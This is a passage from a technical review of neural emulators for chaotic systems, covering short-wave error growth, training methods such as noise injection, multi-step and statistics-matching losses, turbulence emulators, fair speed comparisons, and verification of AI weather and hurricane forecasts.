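Contraction is a different matter. A response of about 1 per unit of time cannot reproduce the decay rate of 12 at k = 2, let alone the rate of about a million for the shortest waves on the grid. The fully connected Lorenz network of Park and colleagues had the same weakness. In the true KS system, a disturbance in the short waves vanishes almost at once. In these emulators it stays, and every step adds a little more. After 100 steps the amplitudes of the short waves were on average roughly 10⁹ to 10¹² times too large in the 27 integrated models. (The true amplitudes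 there are almost zero, so the excess is still small in absolute terms.)

### Where spectral bias comes from

In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained fully connected networks to solve the Poisson equation, which turns a pattern of forcing into a smoother response, and measured the error at each wavenumber. Beyond the longest waves, the error was about the same size at every wavenumber and fell at the same rate during training. This differs from the usual account of spectral bias, in which networks learn long waves first and short ones slowly.

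The bias appears because the true signal gets weaker as the waves get shorter. Suppose the true amplitude at wavenumber k is 1/k⁴ and the network's error is 0.001 at every k. At k = 2 the signal is 0.0625, about 60 times the error. At k = 6 the signal is about 0.0008, and from there on the output is mostly error.

Some architectures fit the usual account. A Fourier neural operator without nonlinearities learns each wave at its own rate, and it learns short waves slowly because smooth training data contain so little of them. When trained on the Poisson equation with forcing of equal strength at all scales, the linear networks learned the solution very accurately, but the nonlinear ones still stopped improving at an error floor. The Poisson equation is not chaotic and the experiment involved no rollouts, but the KS emulators had a similar flat error floor in their short waves.

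Short waves matter in a rollout because the equation couples scales. The term u ∂u/∂x multiplies waves together, and multiplying waves with wavenumbers 30 and 29 yields waves with wavenumbers 59 and 1, so errors at the finest scales can spread to the largest. In the KS tests, the short-wave error after ten steps was almost exactly what the one-step errors would add up to. The emulators were not amplifying short waves more than others, which suggests that reducing the one-step error is the better remedy, at least early in a run. Adding a training penalty on errors in the Fourier spectrum of the rate of change cut the ten-step error of the simplest Fourier model by about three quarters.

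How much a rollout drifts also depends on the architecture. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026), the Fourier neural operator had the best baseline accuracy on the KS equation but degraded most in rollouts, while another architecture, DeepONet, showed the reverse pattern.

### Noise and refinement

A common remedy is to add random noise to the network's inputs during training, so that it learns to handle slightly wrong states. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* proves that input noise of variance σ² adds a term to the squared-error loss, about σ² times the squared size of the network's Jacobian. This term penalizes the network for amplifying small errors in its input.

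Too much noise in the training inputs makes the learned system less chaotic than the true one. Suppose the true rule doubles its input, the inputs have variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The slope that minimizes the squared error is then 2/1.09, or about 1.83, and the growth rate of small errors drops from 0.69 to 0.61 per step. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the change would be negligible.

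The paper's experiments show the same effect in neural networks. One used Lorenz-96, a chaotic system of 60 variables arranged in a ring, with measurement noise at 30% of the data's standard deviation. A network trained on squared error alone had a largest Lyapunov exponent of 1.62, compared with the true value of 2.33. On the original Lorenz system, plain training with 15% noise collapsed the two-lobed attractor to a single repeating loop.

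Refinement instead corrects the network's output. PDE-Refiner adds a little noise to a network's first prediction, has the network remove it, and repeats this several times. Because weak noise mainly obscures the faint, fine-scale features, the network has to learn to restore them. *PDESpectralRefiner* (Luo, 2025) reports that this helps with short waves on the KS equation but can damp them too much in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Luo's version treats each scale differently and lowered both the one-step and the rollout error.

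Even on the KS equation, the benefit may not last. *On conditional diffusion models for PDE simulations* (2024) found that, early in a trajectory, PDE-Refiner captured short waves better than every other method tested, but later it significantly overestimated them. Full diffusion models have a related weakness in turbulent flows. *Lazy Diffusion* (2025) explains that the noising process wipes out the smallest scales almost immediately, so the network gets hardly any usable training signal for them and long rollouts become unstable.

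### Training over several steps

Multi-step training trains the network directly on rollouts. Curriculum training, used for NeuralGCM, compares every step of a run with the data and gradually lengthens the run. The pushforward trick takes less computation. The network rolls forward several steps, but only the last one is used to update the weights, so it learns to continue from its own imperfect states.

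Chaos limits the useful length of these runs. The training gradient contains the product of the Jacobians of all the steps, which grows exponentially in a chaotic system. For the Lorenz system, it grows about 8,000-fold over ten time units. The squared error also becomes uninformative at the end of a long window, where even a perfect emulator would score badly.

*DySLIM* (Schiff, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows how training with shorter windows can fail. On the KS equation, models from curriculum training often blew up soon after passing the number of steps they had trained on. Pushforward models learned the short-term behavior but then settled onto a wrong attractor, where the patterns drifted to the right. In Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid driven by a steady wave-shaped force, predictions from both kinds of model faded towards the mean.

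Ainslie and colleagues propose an intermediate method. They add a term to the loss, the size of the product of the Jacobian and the one-step error, which approximates what that error will become one step later. The Jacobian is the emulator's own, so the method doesn't need the system's equations. On the simplest integrated Fourier model, it cut the error after ten steps to about a sixth. It also slowed error growth slightly, from time to the power 0.956 to time to the power 0.916. Several fully connected models still drifted.

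### Matching the long-run statistics

DySLIM adds a term to any of these losses that measures how much the distribution of the emulator's states differs from the true one. During training, the emulator moves a batch of states forward several steps to produce the set that is compared with true states. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar states are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. The ordinary forecast loss is still needed because a model that copied its input would preserve the distribution perfectly.

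Schiff and colleagues report better short forecasts and better statistics on the Lorenz system, the KS equation and Kolmogorov flow, with almost no extra training time. On Kolmogorov flow with curriculum training, the error in the energy at each scale fell from 0.054 to 0.016. In one case, with one-step training, a version of this error weighted toward the energetic large scales rose from 0.0044 to 0.0085.

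*Learning to Emulate Chaos* trains a second network to find statistics on which the emulator's states differ from the data, and trains the emulator to remove those differences while keeping its one-step error low. The table shows the version modeled on a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, trained on a single noisy trajectory and tested at the same noise level. Lower values are better throughout.

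| System | Training | Error in distribution of states | Error in energy spectrum | One-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96 | Squared error | 0.298 | 0.307 | 0.362 |
| Lorenz-96 | With adversarial term | 0.151 | 0.145 | 0.371 |
| KS equation | Squared error | 0.454 | 0.351 | 0.370 |
| KS equation | With adversarial term | 0.339 | 0.148 | 0.375 |
| Kolmogorov flow | Squared error | 0.660 | 0.249 | 0.381 |
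| Kolmogorov flow | With adversarial term | 0.273 | 0.157 | 0.424 |

The statistics improve a lot, while the one-step error gets slightly worse, by 11% on Kolmogorov flow. The adversarial emulator of Lorenz-96 had a Lyapunov exponent of 2.336, against a true value of 2.334, so a learned model can reproduce chaotic growth when it is trained to match the right statistics. The choice of statistics matters, because hand-picked ones made both statistical scores worse than plain training did on the KS equation when the test was free of noise. The method also assumes a fixed attractor, which a warming climate does not have.

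Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, target the Jacobian instead. Park and colleagues needed the true equations to compute it, but Ko and colleagues estimate the same information from recorded data. For each state, they find other recorded states nearby, look up where each went next, and train the model to stretch and squeeze the group in the same way. They leave out the closest neighbors because measurement noise would swamp such small separations.

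One comparison tested the neighborhood method against plain trajectory training and DySLIM on three systems with three to six variables each. With 1% noise, plain training did about as well as the other two on short forecasts and long-run statistics, but it fell behind on both as the noise rose to 10%. DySLIM had slightly better long-run statistics than the neighborhood method but much less accurate Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents.

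This helps reconcile DySLIM's better short forecasts with the adversarial method's worse one-step error. A model can be slightly less accurate over one step and still follow the true trajectory for longer if it amplifies errors at a more realistic rate. The neighborhood method will be hard to apply to large systems, because halving the search radius leaves a quarter of the neighbors on an attractor of dimension 2 but only about one in a million on an attractor of dimension 20. The team also tuned both its own method and DySLIM on noise-free data, which real measurements cannot provide.

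### Forecasting the averages separately

Li, Ding and Li (2026), in *CASEM*, leave the emulator unchanged and add a small model that predicts a few aggregates, such as regional averages. At each step, the small model's forecast corrects the emulator's state. The small model never receives the emulator's output, so drift in the emulator cannot affect the aggregate forecasts.

Their error bound shows when this pays. Let ρ be the share of the emulator's accumulated squared error that lies in the aggregates, and q the small model's error on those aggregates relative to the emulator's. Let γ be the reduction in total error, per unit of aggregate error, that perfect aggregates would bring, and B the sensitivity of the corrected run to mistakes in the aggregate forecasts. Then

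corrected error / original error ≤ [√(1 − ργ) + B√(ρq)]² + ρq

With ρ = 0.8 and γ = B = 1, the bound is 0.46 if q is 0.05, so the error falls by more than half. If q is 0.5, the bound is 1.57, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. Adding aggregates raises ρ but can also raise q. On the Fisher–KPP equation, a model of spreading fronts, going from 16 to 32 wave components made the corrected forecasts worse, even though corrections based on the true values improved.

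The gains were largest late in the rollout. For a Fourier-type network emulating a simplified equation for the global atmosphere, the correction barely changed the error at 50 steps (0.159 to 0.154) but cut it from 4.98 to 1.72 at 1,000 steps. The three aggregates without an emulator gave an error of 1.09 at 1,000 steps.

Li and colleagues also corrected two existing climate emulators, ACE and Spherical DYffusion, with forecasts of regional water content. Over ten years, the error in the time-averaged fields fell by 66.6% and 46.3%, while the error in the state at each moment fell by only 15.9% and 2.8%. This difference is about what one would expect in a chaotic system. The small model here is a fitted seasonal cycle and trend plus a linear forecast of slow departures from them. It can therefore keep an emulator close to the climate it was fitted to, but it has no obvious way to anticipate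 a climate that departs from the fitted trend.

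## Turbulence experiments: speed, accuracy and unfamiliar flows

Turbulence is irregular fluid motion in which eddies of very different sizes coexist. In three dimensions, large eddies stretch and break up into smaller ones, and energy passes to smaller and smaller eddies until friction within the fluid turns it into heat.

The Reynolds number measures how far the fluid's motion outweighs that friction:

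Re = UL/ν

where U is a typical speed, L a typical size and ν the viscosity. A finger drawn through water at 10 centimetres a second gives a Reynolds number of about 1,500. Air flowing past a lorry at motorway speed gives several million.

The ratio in size between the largest and smallest eddies grows as Re^(3/4), where Re is the Reynolds number. To capture every eddy, a grid needs that many points in each of three directions, and the time steps have to shrink in the same proportion. The total computation therefore grows as Re³, so a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number requires a thousand times as much. For a two-metre aircraft wing, the smallest eddies are about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Engineers usually simulate only the large eddies and approximate the effect of the rest, a method called large-eddy simulation.

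### Correcting a coarse solver

In *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics*, Kochkov, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to compensate for a coarse grid with a neural network. They tested this hybrid model mainly on two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow at a Reynolds number of 1,000, using 64 grid points per side, compared with 2,048 in the reference simulation.

The solver they started from divides the fluid into cells. To calculate how much momentum passes between cells, it needs the velocity at their boundary, which it estimates from nearby values with a fixed formula. The simplest formula averages the two neighboring values, so 2 and 4 give 3. The average is fine when the velocity varies smoothly but poor when it changes sharply between the two points.

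In the team's main method, learned interpolation, a network chooses the interpolation weights according to the surrounding flow. For neighbouring values of 2 and 4, for example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 2.4. The weights must add up to one, and the solver still conserves momentum and keeps the fluid incompressible. In a simpler version, learned correction, the coarse solver completes its step and a network then adds an estimate of the error. The team trained both versions by comparing 32-step runs with the fine simulation.

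Learned interpolation was as accurate as the ordinary solver on a grid about ten times finer in each direction. In two dimensions, a grid that fine needs 100 times as many points and ten times as many time steps. The network made each step about 12 times slower, so the overall speedup was 1,000/12, or roughly 80-fold. In a large-eddy simulation at a Reynolds number of 100,000, the effective resolution was eight times finer, which works out to a speedup of about 40-fold. Kochkov later led the work on NeuralGCM, which applies the same idea to the atmosphere.

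### Replacing the solver

A fully learned simulator, like most weather emulators, contains no flow equations. It therefore does not need the very short time steps that keep a conventional solver stable, but its structure does not guarantee that it conserves momentum.

*TurtLES* (Platenburg, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues, 2026) tested four such simulators on three-dimensional flow behind bars of many shapes, at Reynolds numbers from 1,000 to 3,900. Each state had 3 million to 11 million points. Each network trained for about 20 hours on 320 simulated flows, then predicted 400-step runs of 40 other flows from the same range of conditions. In the table, predicting the average of each quantity at every point would give an error of 1.

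| Model | Error, steps 1–50 | Error, steps 301–399 | GPU-seconds per flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-PDE | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1,073 |
| UPT | 0.65 | 5.12 | 835 |
| Transolver++ | 2.33 | 31.24 | 1,148 |
| GINO | 3.18 | 33.12 | 4,097 |
| Conventional solver | reference | reference | 13,160 |

Chaos cannot explain errors of 5 or 30. By this measure, two unrelated snapshots of the same wake would differ by at most about 1.4, so three of the networks were no longer producing realistic flows. Platenburg and colleagues also scored a forecast that repeats the first frame. That forecast matched the average energy at each scale reasonably well, so a good energy spectrum alone is weak evidence that a model has learned the motion.

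Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, measured how much of the failure is due to chaos. They emulated turbulence in a box with 128 points per side. Their baseline network broke down after a median of 21 steps, about one turnover time (the time a large eddy takes to turn over once). They also ran the true solver twice from states 5% apart, a difference as large as the network's one-step error. The two runs took six turnover times to lose half their correlation, so chaos acted too slowly to explain the network's breakdown.

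The network was amplifying errors that the fluid does not amplify. In its most sensitive direction, it multiplied a small disturbance by 2.86 in one step, while the largest factor the team found for the real dynamics was 1.036. The team collected states where the network had strayed or seemed likely to fail, ran the solver from each, and added the results to the training data. The median time to failure rose to 721 steps, or 36 turnover times. Adding the same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 47 steps. The network had lacked examples of how the fluid behaves away from its attractor. A solver can generate these examples on demand, but historical records contain few of them.

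### Flows unlike the training data

Kochkov and colleagues tested their trained models on three kinds of unfamiliar flow. In the first, the domain was twice as large, and accuracy was essentially unchanged because the network uses only the flow near each point. In the second, no force drove the flow and the turbulence died away, so both the eddy sizes and the Reynolds number changed during the run. Learned interpolation was still as accurate as a solver on a grid about seven times finer.

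The third test raised the Reynolds number from 1,000 to 4,000. The smallest eddies in two-dimensional turbulence shrink as 1/√Re, so they were half the size. The team halved the grid spacing so that these eddies covered as many cells as they had in training, and the model again matched a solver on a grid seven times finer. The transfer relied on using a known scaling law to make the new flow resemble the training flows.

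The fully learned models in the same study generally did worse than the hybrids. Each design was trained nine times from different random starting weights, and the results varied widely, especially on the unfamiliar flows, but a few runs beat the hybrids. This is fairly good evidence that built-in physics helps models transfer to unfamiliar flows, but it covers only two fully learned designs from 2021.

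A more recent test did without the rescaling. Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, trained networks on two-dimensional flow at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at about 10,000, on the same grid. The average errors over ten predicted steps were:

| Method | Error at Re ≈ 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last known frame | 61% |
| Fourier neural operator | 47% |
| Copy from the most similar stored flow | 41% |
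| U-Net | 35% |

A U-Net, which processes an image at several resolutions at once, did best, but it had 17 times as many weights as the Fourier network, so the comparison between designs was uneven. Training it for 50 passes through the data instead of 10 cut its error on familiar flows from 3.3% to 1.5%, but its error on the new ones stayed at 33.9%. Like a Lorenz emulator without r, the networks had no input for the viscosity. They could in principle have inferred it from the ten frames they received, but training at a single value did not require them to learn how.

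Training on a broader range of flows helps, up to a point. In *Modeling Fluid Dynamics with Physics Pre-trained Operator Learning* (2025), a pre-trained model was tested without retraining on flows outside its training range. Its relative error rose from 0.30 to 0.44 as the Reynolds number increased, and from 0.27 to 0.44 as the driving force got stronger. The model got the large-scale pattern right but distorted the cores of the vortices. Retraining on just ten runs from the new conditions improved the forecasts at every Reynolds number tested. *Machine learning in fluid dynamics* (2025) also recommends such retraining, and warns that models outside their trained region can fail "spectacularly".

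Foundation models take this further by training one network on many kinds of physics and then fine-tuning it for a particular problem. They need large shared datasets such as The Well, which holds about 15 terabytes of simulations from sixteen physical settings, although most of its three-dimensional cases have at most 128 points per side. According to *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, the strongest single baseline on The Well was a modernized U-Net.

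*Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (2026) compares a foundation model with laboratory experiments on the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which a heavy fluid sinks into a lighter one below it. The coefficient α describes how fast the mixed layer grows, and its value differs between idealized simulations and experiments. After fine-tuning on such simulations alone, the model predicted late growth within the experimental range, near α = 0.07. This is encouraging, but the model may have captured the physics better than its training simulations, or it may have made an error that happened to bring α closer to the experimental value. One coefficient is not enough to determine which. The team did not expect agreement early in the experiment, when removing the barrier between the fluids disturbs the flow in a way that the simulations leave out.

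### Faster than what?

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed studies that compared the speed of machine learning and standard solvers on fluid equations. Their rules for a fair comparison were that the two methods should be equally accurate or take equally long, and that the standard solver should be efficient for the problem. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules.

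Speed should be compared at equal accuracy, because any solver can run faster on a coarser grid. If an emulator with 5% error is 1,000 times faster than a solver with 0.01% error, the fair comparison is with the same solver on a grid coarse enough to raise its error to 5%, where it runs much faster. McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten published results against stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method outperformed the emulator. The original Fourier neural operator kept an advantage, but its reported thousandfold speed-up fell to sevenfold.

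The 80-fold speed-up reported by Kochkov and colleagues was among the results that did not hold up. They had compared their model at equal accuracy, but with a solver that is slow for this kind of flow. Their model was slightly slower than a pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves. However, pseudo-spectral methods work best on smooth flows in a box whose opposite edges join up, as in this benchmark. Kochkov and colleagues chose their solver because it also handles walls and irregular shapes. The speed-up might hold in those cases, but they did not test it.

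Much of the same Google team then tried the harder baseline, a spectral solver. In *Learning to correct spectral methods for simulating turbulent flows*, Dresdner, Kochkov and colleagues (2022) added a network to the solver. The hybrid was two to four times more accurate than the plain solver at the same resolution but took about twice as long. In two dimensions, computing time grows as the cube of the resolution, so the plain solver could use a grid about 26% finer in the time the hybrid takes. The hybrid still has some advantage on the turbulence test, but far less than 80-fold.

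This bears on newer speed claims, though it doesn't undo the findings on transfer, which compare learned models with one another. The emulators in *TurtLES* used 3 to 16 times less compute than the solver. That modest gain would probably shrink at equal accuracy, because they were compared with the accurate solver that produced the data. Simulating the 320 training flows also took about 4.2 million GPU-seconds, so the most accurate emulator would have to replace the solver on roughly 350 further flows before it saved any compute overall.

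McGreivy and Hakim ended their search in April 2023 and left out weather and climate models, so the 79% does not apply to those.

### Beating the solver that made the data

The usual comparison can also be unfair to the emulator. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) shows that an emulator can sometimes be more accurate than the solver whose output it learned from.

Koehler's thesis, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, has a case simple enough to work through by hand. Diffusion smooths out waves along a line, and short waves fade fastest. Take a wave that is p grid points long and write c for cos(2π/p). For one choice of diffusion rate and time step, the exact solution multiplies the wave by e^(−π²/p²) at each step, while a common approximate solver multiplies it by 1/(1 + 0.5(1 − c)). The emulator is a formula with one adjustable number,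 θ:

new value = (1 − θ) × old value + θ × average of the two neighbours

The emulator multiplies the wave by 1 − θ(1 − c). Suppose the training data contain only waves six points long, for which c is 0.5. The solver multiplies these waves by 0.8, and the emulator reproduces this with θ = 0.4.

| Wave length (grid points) | Exact factor | Training solver | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.946 |
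| 6 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.667 | 0.600 |

On four-point waves the emulator's error is 0.06, less than half the solver's 0.127, even though the emulator was trained only on the solver's inexact output. The solver damps short waves too little. The emulator's formula damps them more strongly, which happens to cancel part of the solver's error. On twelve-point waves the same bias makes the emulator less accurate than the solver. If the solver had used the emulator's formula, training would have recovered the solver's value of θ and reproduced all its errors.

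An emulator can also be slightly less accurate than the solver at the first step and then accumulate less error over a rollout. Koehler and Thuerey saw this with every type of network they tried, from convolutional networks to transformers. They tested the advection equation, in which a pattern drifts along unchanged, and the Burgers equation, a simple model of steepening waves. Neither is turbulence, and Koehler and Thuerey do not claim that the effect always occurs. It requires a solver with a sizeable, systematic error and a network whose own bias acts in the opposite direction.

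A neural emulator also cannot restore information that the data never contained. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, points out that many arrangements of small eddies look identical on a coarse grid. A network trained on squared error therefore blurs them together, just as it blurs a storm when the forecast is uncertain. Making the network larger does not help.

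The effect complicates benchmarks. If the same imperfect solver supplies both the training data and the test answers, any improvement an emulator makes on the solver counts as an error. Platenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they measure every error against their own approximate solver. A fairer test would compare the emulator with a more accurate simulation or with observations.

### Why weather is an easier target

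Duraisamy uses the same reasoning to explain why emulators have done so well on weather. The real atmosphere has a Reynolds number of around 10¹², but ERA5 smooths away the small scales, and the remaining flow behaves as if its Reynolds number were between 1,000 and 10,000. A ten-day forecast also lasts only three to five error-doubling times, and the usual scores favor forecasts that get the large-scale pattern right. In a rotating detonation engine, by contrast, the chemistry is so fast that a few milliseconds span 10,000 Lyapunov times or more, and filtering out the small scales would remove the detonation itself.

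For problems like that, Duraisamy proposes alternating between the two kinds of model. The emulator advances the flow for a while, then a full solver takes over for a few steps to regenerate the fine detail before errors build up. The solver's share of the steps limits the speedup. If it computes 10 steps in every 100, the combination can never be more than ten times faster than the solver alone, however fast the emulator is. The proposal is based on an argument about error growth and earlier work on simplified models, not on a direct comparison of hybrid and fully learned emulators.

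## Weather forecasts scored against what happened

Weather services run the trajectory test on emulators every day, comparing them with the best physics-based models. Each forecast can be checked within about two weeks, so scores accumulate quickly, and emulators now lead on most of them. The main exception has been the strength of tropical cyclones, where the result depends heavily on how engineers train the network.

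### How to score a forecast

The usual score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome across all grid points. Squaring the gaps can give a better score to a forecast that is certain to be wrong. Suppose a town has equal chances of a 40-knot wind or none, depending on which side a storm passes. A forecast of 40 knots has a squared error of 0 or 1,600, which averages 800. A forecast of 20 knots has a squared error of 400 either way, so it scores better on average. Networks trained on squared error produce blurred maps for this reason.

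ECMWF faced this trade-off in May 2026, when it upgraded AIFS Single, the version of its emulator that gives one forecast. The upgrade made the forecasts less smooth and their RMSE slightly worse. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still consider the new version more useful. The upgrade also made the forecast pattern of rising and sinking air in the tropics realistic, but this did not directly improve the scores, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

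The CRPS removes the reward for blurring, because it subtracts half the average distance between ensemble members from their average distance to the outcome. If half the members of a large ensemble forecast 0 knots for the town and half forecast 40, their average distance to the outcome is 20, whether the wind turns out to be 0 or 40 knots. The average distance between two random members is also 20, so the score is 20 − 10 = 10. An ensemble whose members all forecast 20 knots has no spread to subtract and scores 20, which is twice as bad.

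Google's WeatherNext models train on two members at a time. With two members, the formula gives a score of zero if the outcome falls between them, and otherwise the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. Placing the members as far apart as possible does not minimize this score. Both come from the same network with different random noise, so training cannot assign one to each side of the outcome. If the spread is too wide, both often land on the same side, far from the outcome.

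A remaining weakness is that the training score is calculated separately for each place. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain. An ensemble in which it rains on both towns or neither gets the same score as one in which it always rains on exactly one of them, although a flood forecaster needs to tell these apart. The network behind WeatherNext 2 deals with this indirectly. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* explains that the network draws only 32 random numbers at each step of each forecast, and that these alter the network in the same way everywhere on the globe. Differences between ensemble members therefore tend to be coherent weather patterns.

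When Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3's rainfall forecasts over larger and larger areas, they found no systematic loss of skill. Individual forecasts still have flaws. Rain maps show faint hexagons that match the network's internal mesh, station temperatures jump every six hours, and a single ensemble member can be too warm or too cold over the whole planet for one step. Averaging over many members hides some of these flaws, and medians and probabilities hide most of them.

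The other choice is what to count as the outcome. Developers usually score against ECMWF's analysis, which covers the globe but contains some of the physics-based model's errors. Weather stations and rain gauges provide a more independent check where they exist.

### From single forecasts to ensembles

The first emulators to rival the best physics-based models were Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, both published in 2023. Each produced a single forecast, smoothed by training on squared error. GenCast was the first to clearly outperform ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and its successors are the models to judge the field by today. Until May 2026, ECMWF ran outside developers' AI models live alongside its own.

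WeatherNext 2 beat GenCast on most measures for 2023, a year that its developers kept out of its training data. Each of its four networks took about 490 chip-days to train, for a total of a little over five chip-years. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, eight times faster than GenCast.

WeatherNext 3 is larger than its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, and uses more compute. Its grid for surface weather is 0.1° (about 11 km), compared with 0.25° for WeatherNext 2. Training took 13.7 chip-years across two generations of chips. Each ensemble member takes 6.3 minutes on four chips, about 25 times the chip time of WeatherNext 2, so a full 64-member ensemble takes about 27 chip-hours.

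Rasp and colleagues report gains of roughly 5% over WeatherNext 2 on variables above the surface at medium range, equivalent to about six hours of extra lead time. Forecasting has traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, so a six-hour gain would have taken about two and a half years. This one came a little over a year after WeatherNext 2.

The size of the gains depends heavily on which observations are used for scoring. At weather stations absent from the network's training data, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than that of ENS at short lead times. For rainfall, the largest early gains were 60% against a NASA satellite product, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. The satellite comparison favors the model, which was trained on that same product. The gauges are the cleanest test, and the gain there is real but much smaller. The evaluation excludes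 heavy rain because there were too few cases above 4 mm in six hours.

ECMWF's own emulator also outperforms ENS, the centre's physics-based system. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the emulator's medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller for most variables, both near the ground and higher up. For rainfall the gain was about 10%, or half a day to a day of lead time. The emulator led even though a model upgrade in November 2024 had given ENS its largest improvement above the surface since 2011.

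A comparison of the newest emulators covers 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 beat ECMWF's ensemble emulator, AIFS ENS v2, by about 10% above the surface in the first week of the forecast. The comparison was slightly uneven because Rasp and colleagues scored the models against slightly different versions of the same analysis. They found that such differences matter near the surface, but WeatherNext 3 still led on most surface variables after they allowed for this. The test was also short, covering only six weeks of northern summer.

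### The 2025 hurricane season

Tropical cyclones provide the most demanding record of real-time forecasts. After each season, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) reconstructs what every storm did and scores its official forecasts and the models against that reconstruction. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, and intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum sustained wind.

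Some storms are easier to predict than others, so NHC also reports skill, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline uses only past storms and the current storm's recent movement, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

NHC first used AI models in real time during the 2025 season. The table shows average track errors from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), converted from nautical miles to kilometres. Every row covers the same set of forecasts.

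| Track error (km) | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 | 51 | 97 | 207 |
| Google DeepMind | 49 | 123 | 321 | 51 | 84 | 162 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 70 | 190 | 323 | 65 | 131 | 252 |
| US physics-based model (GFS) | 85 | 238 | 671 | 56 | 145 | 295 |
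| Baseline | 164 | 544 | 794 | 133 | 428 | 748 |

At three days in the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 18% lower than the official forecast's and 35% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based model. Its skill was 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast. At five days, the three had nearly equal errors in the Atlantic, while in the eastern Pacific DeepMind's lead over the official forecast widened to 22%.

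The samples are small, since only 59 five-day forecasts were scored in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to be right or wrong together. The comparison also omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's model came online late.

For intensity the picture is different:

| Intensity error (knots) | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
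|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| US regional hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

DeepMind's model matched the human forecasters in the Atlantic and trailed them in the eastern Pacific, where the regional hurricane model was best at five days. DeepMind's model did far better than ECMWF's global physics-based model, which was barely better than the baseline in the Atlantic and worse than it in the Pacific. The Atlantic season was hard to forecast, with three Category 5 hurricanes, and errors in the official intensity forecasts from two and a half days onwards were 40–50% above their five-year average.

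Forecasters had DeepMind's output when they wrote the official forecast, so the two are not independent. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. NHC's own track figures for 2025 don't support that. He has a better case on consistency, because forecasters deliberately avoid abrupt changes from one run to the next. He also said the AI models identified very early the track and strength of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica.

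Cangialosi and Martinez, who score the forecasts for NHC, are also among the many co-authors of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on DeepMind's system. But NHC fixes its scoring rules in advance, and they leave little room for favouritism.

### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

DeepMind's model has kept its lead in track forecasting for a second year. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports scores that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and another co-author of the *Nature* paper, compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Up to 6 September, the model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. On intensity, it only kept pace with the official forecast. The best intensity guidance came from HCCA, which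 blends several models and corrects each for its recent biases. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than NHC's.

Hurricane Isaias made landfall at Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes a comparison of forecasts of the storm's position by HurriLab, a weather company founded by a former NHC employee. HurriLab used the energy score, which works like the CRPS but on positions. It penalises distance between the ensemble members and the true centre, and rewards justified spread. DeepMind's models scored best by a clear margin, followed by the European and American AI ensembles, with the two physics-based ensembles last.

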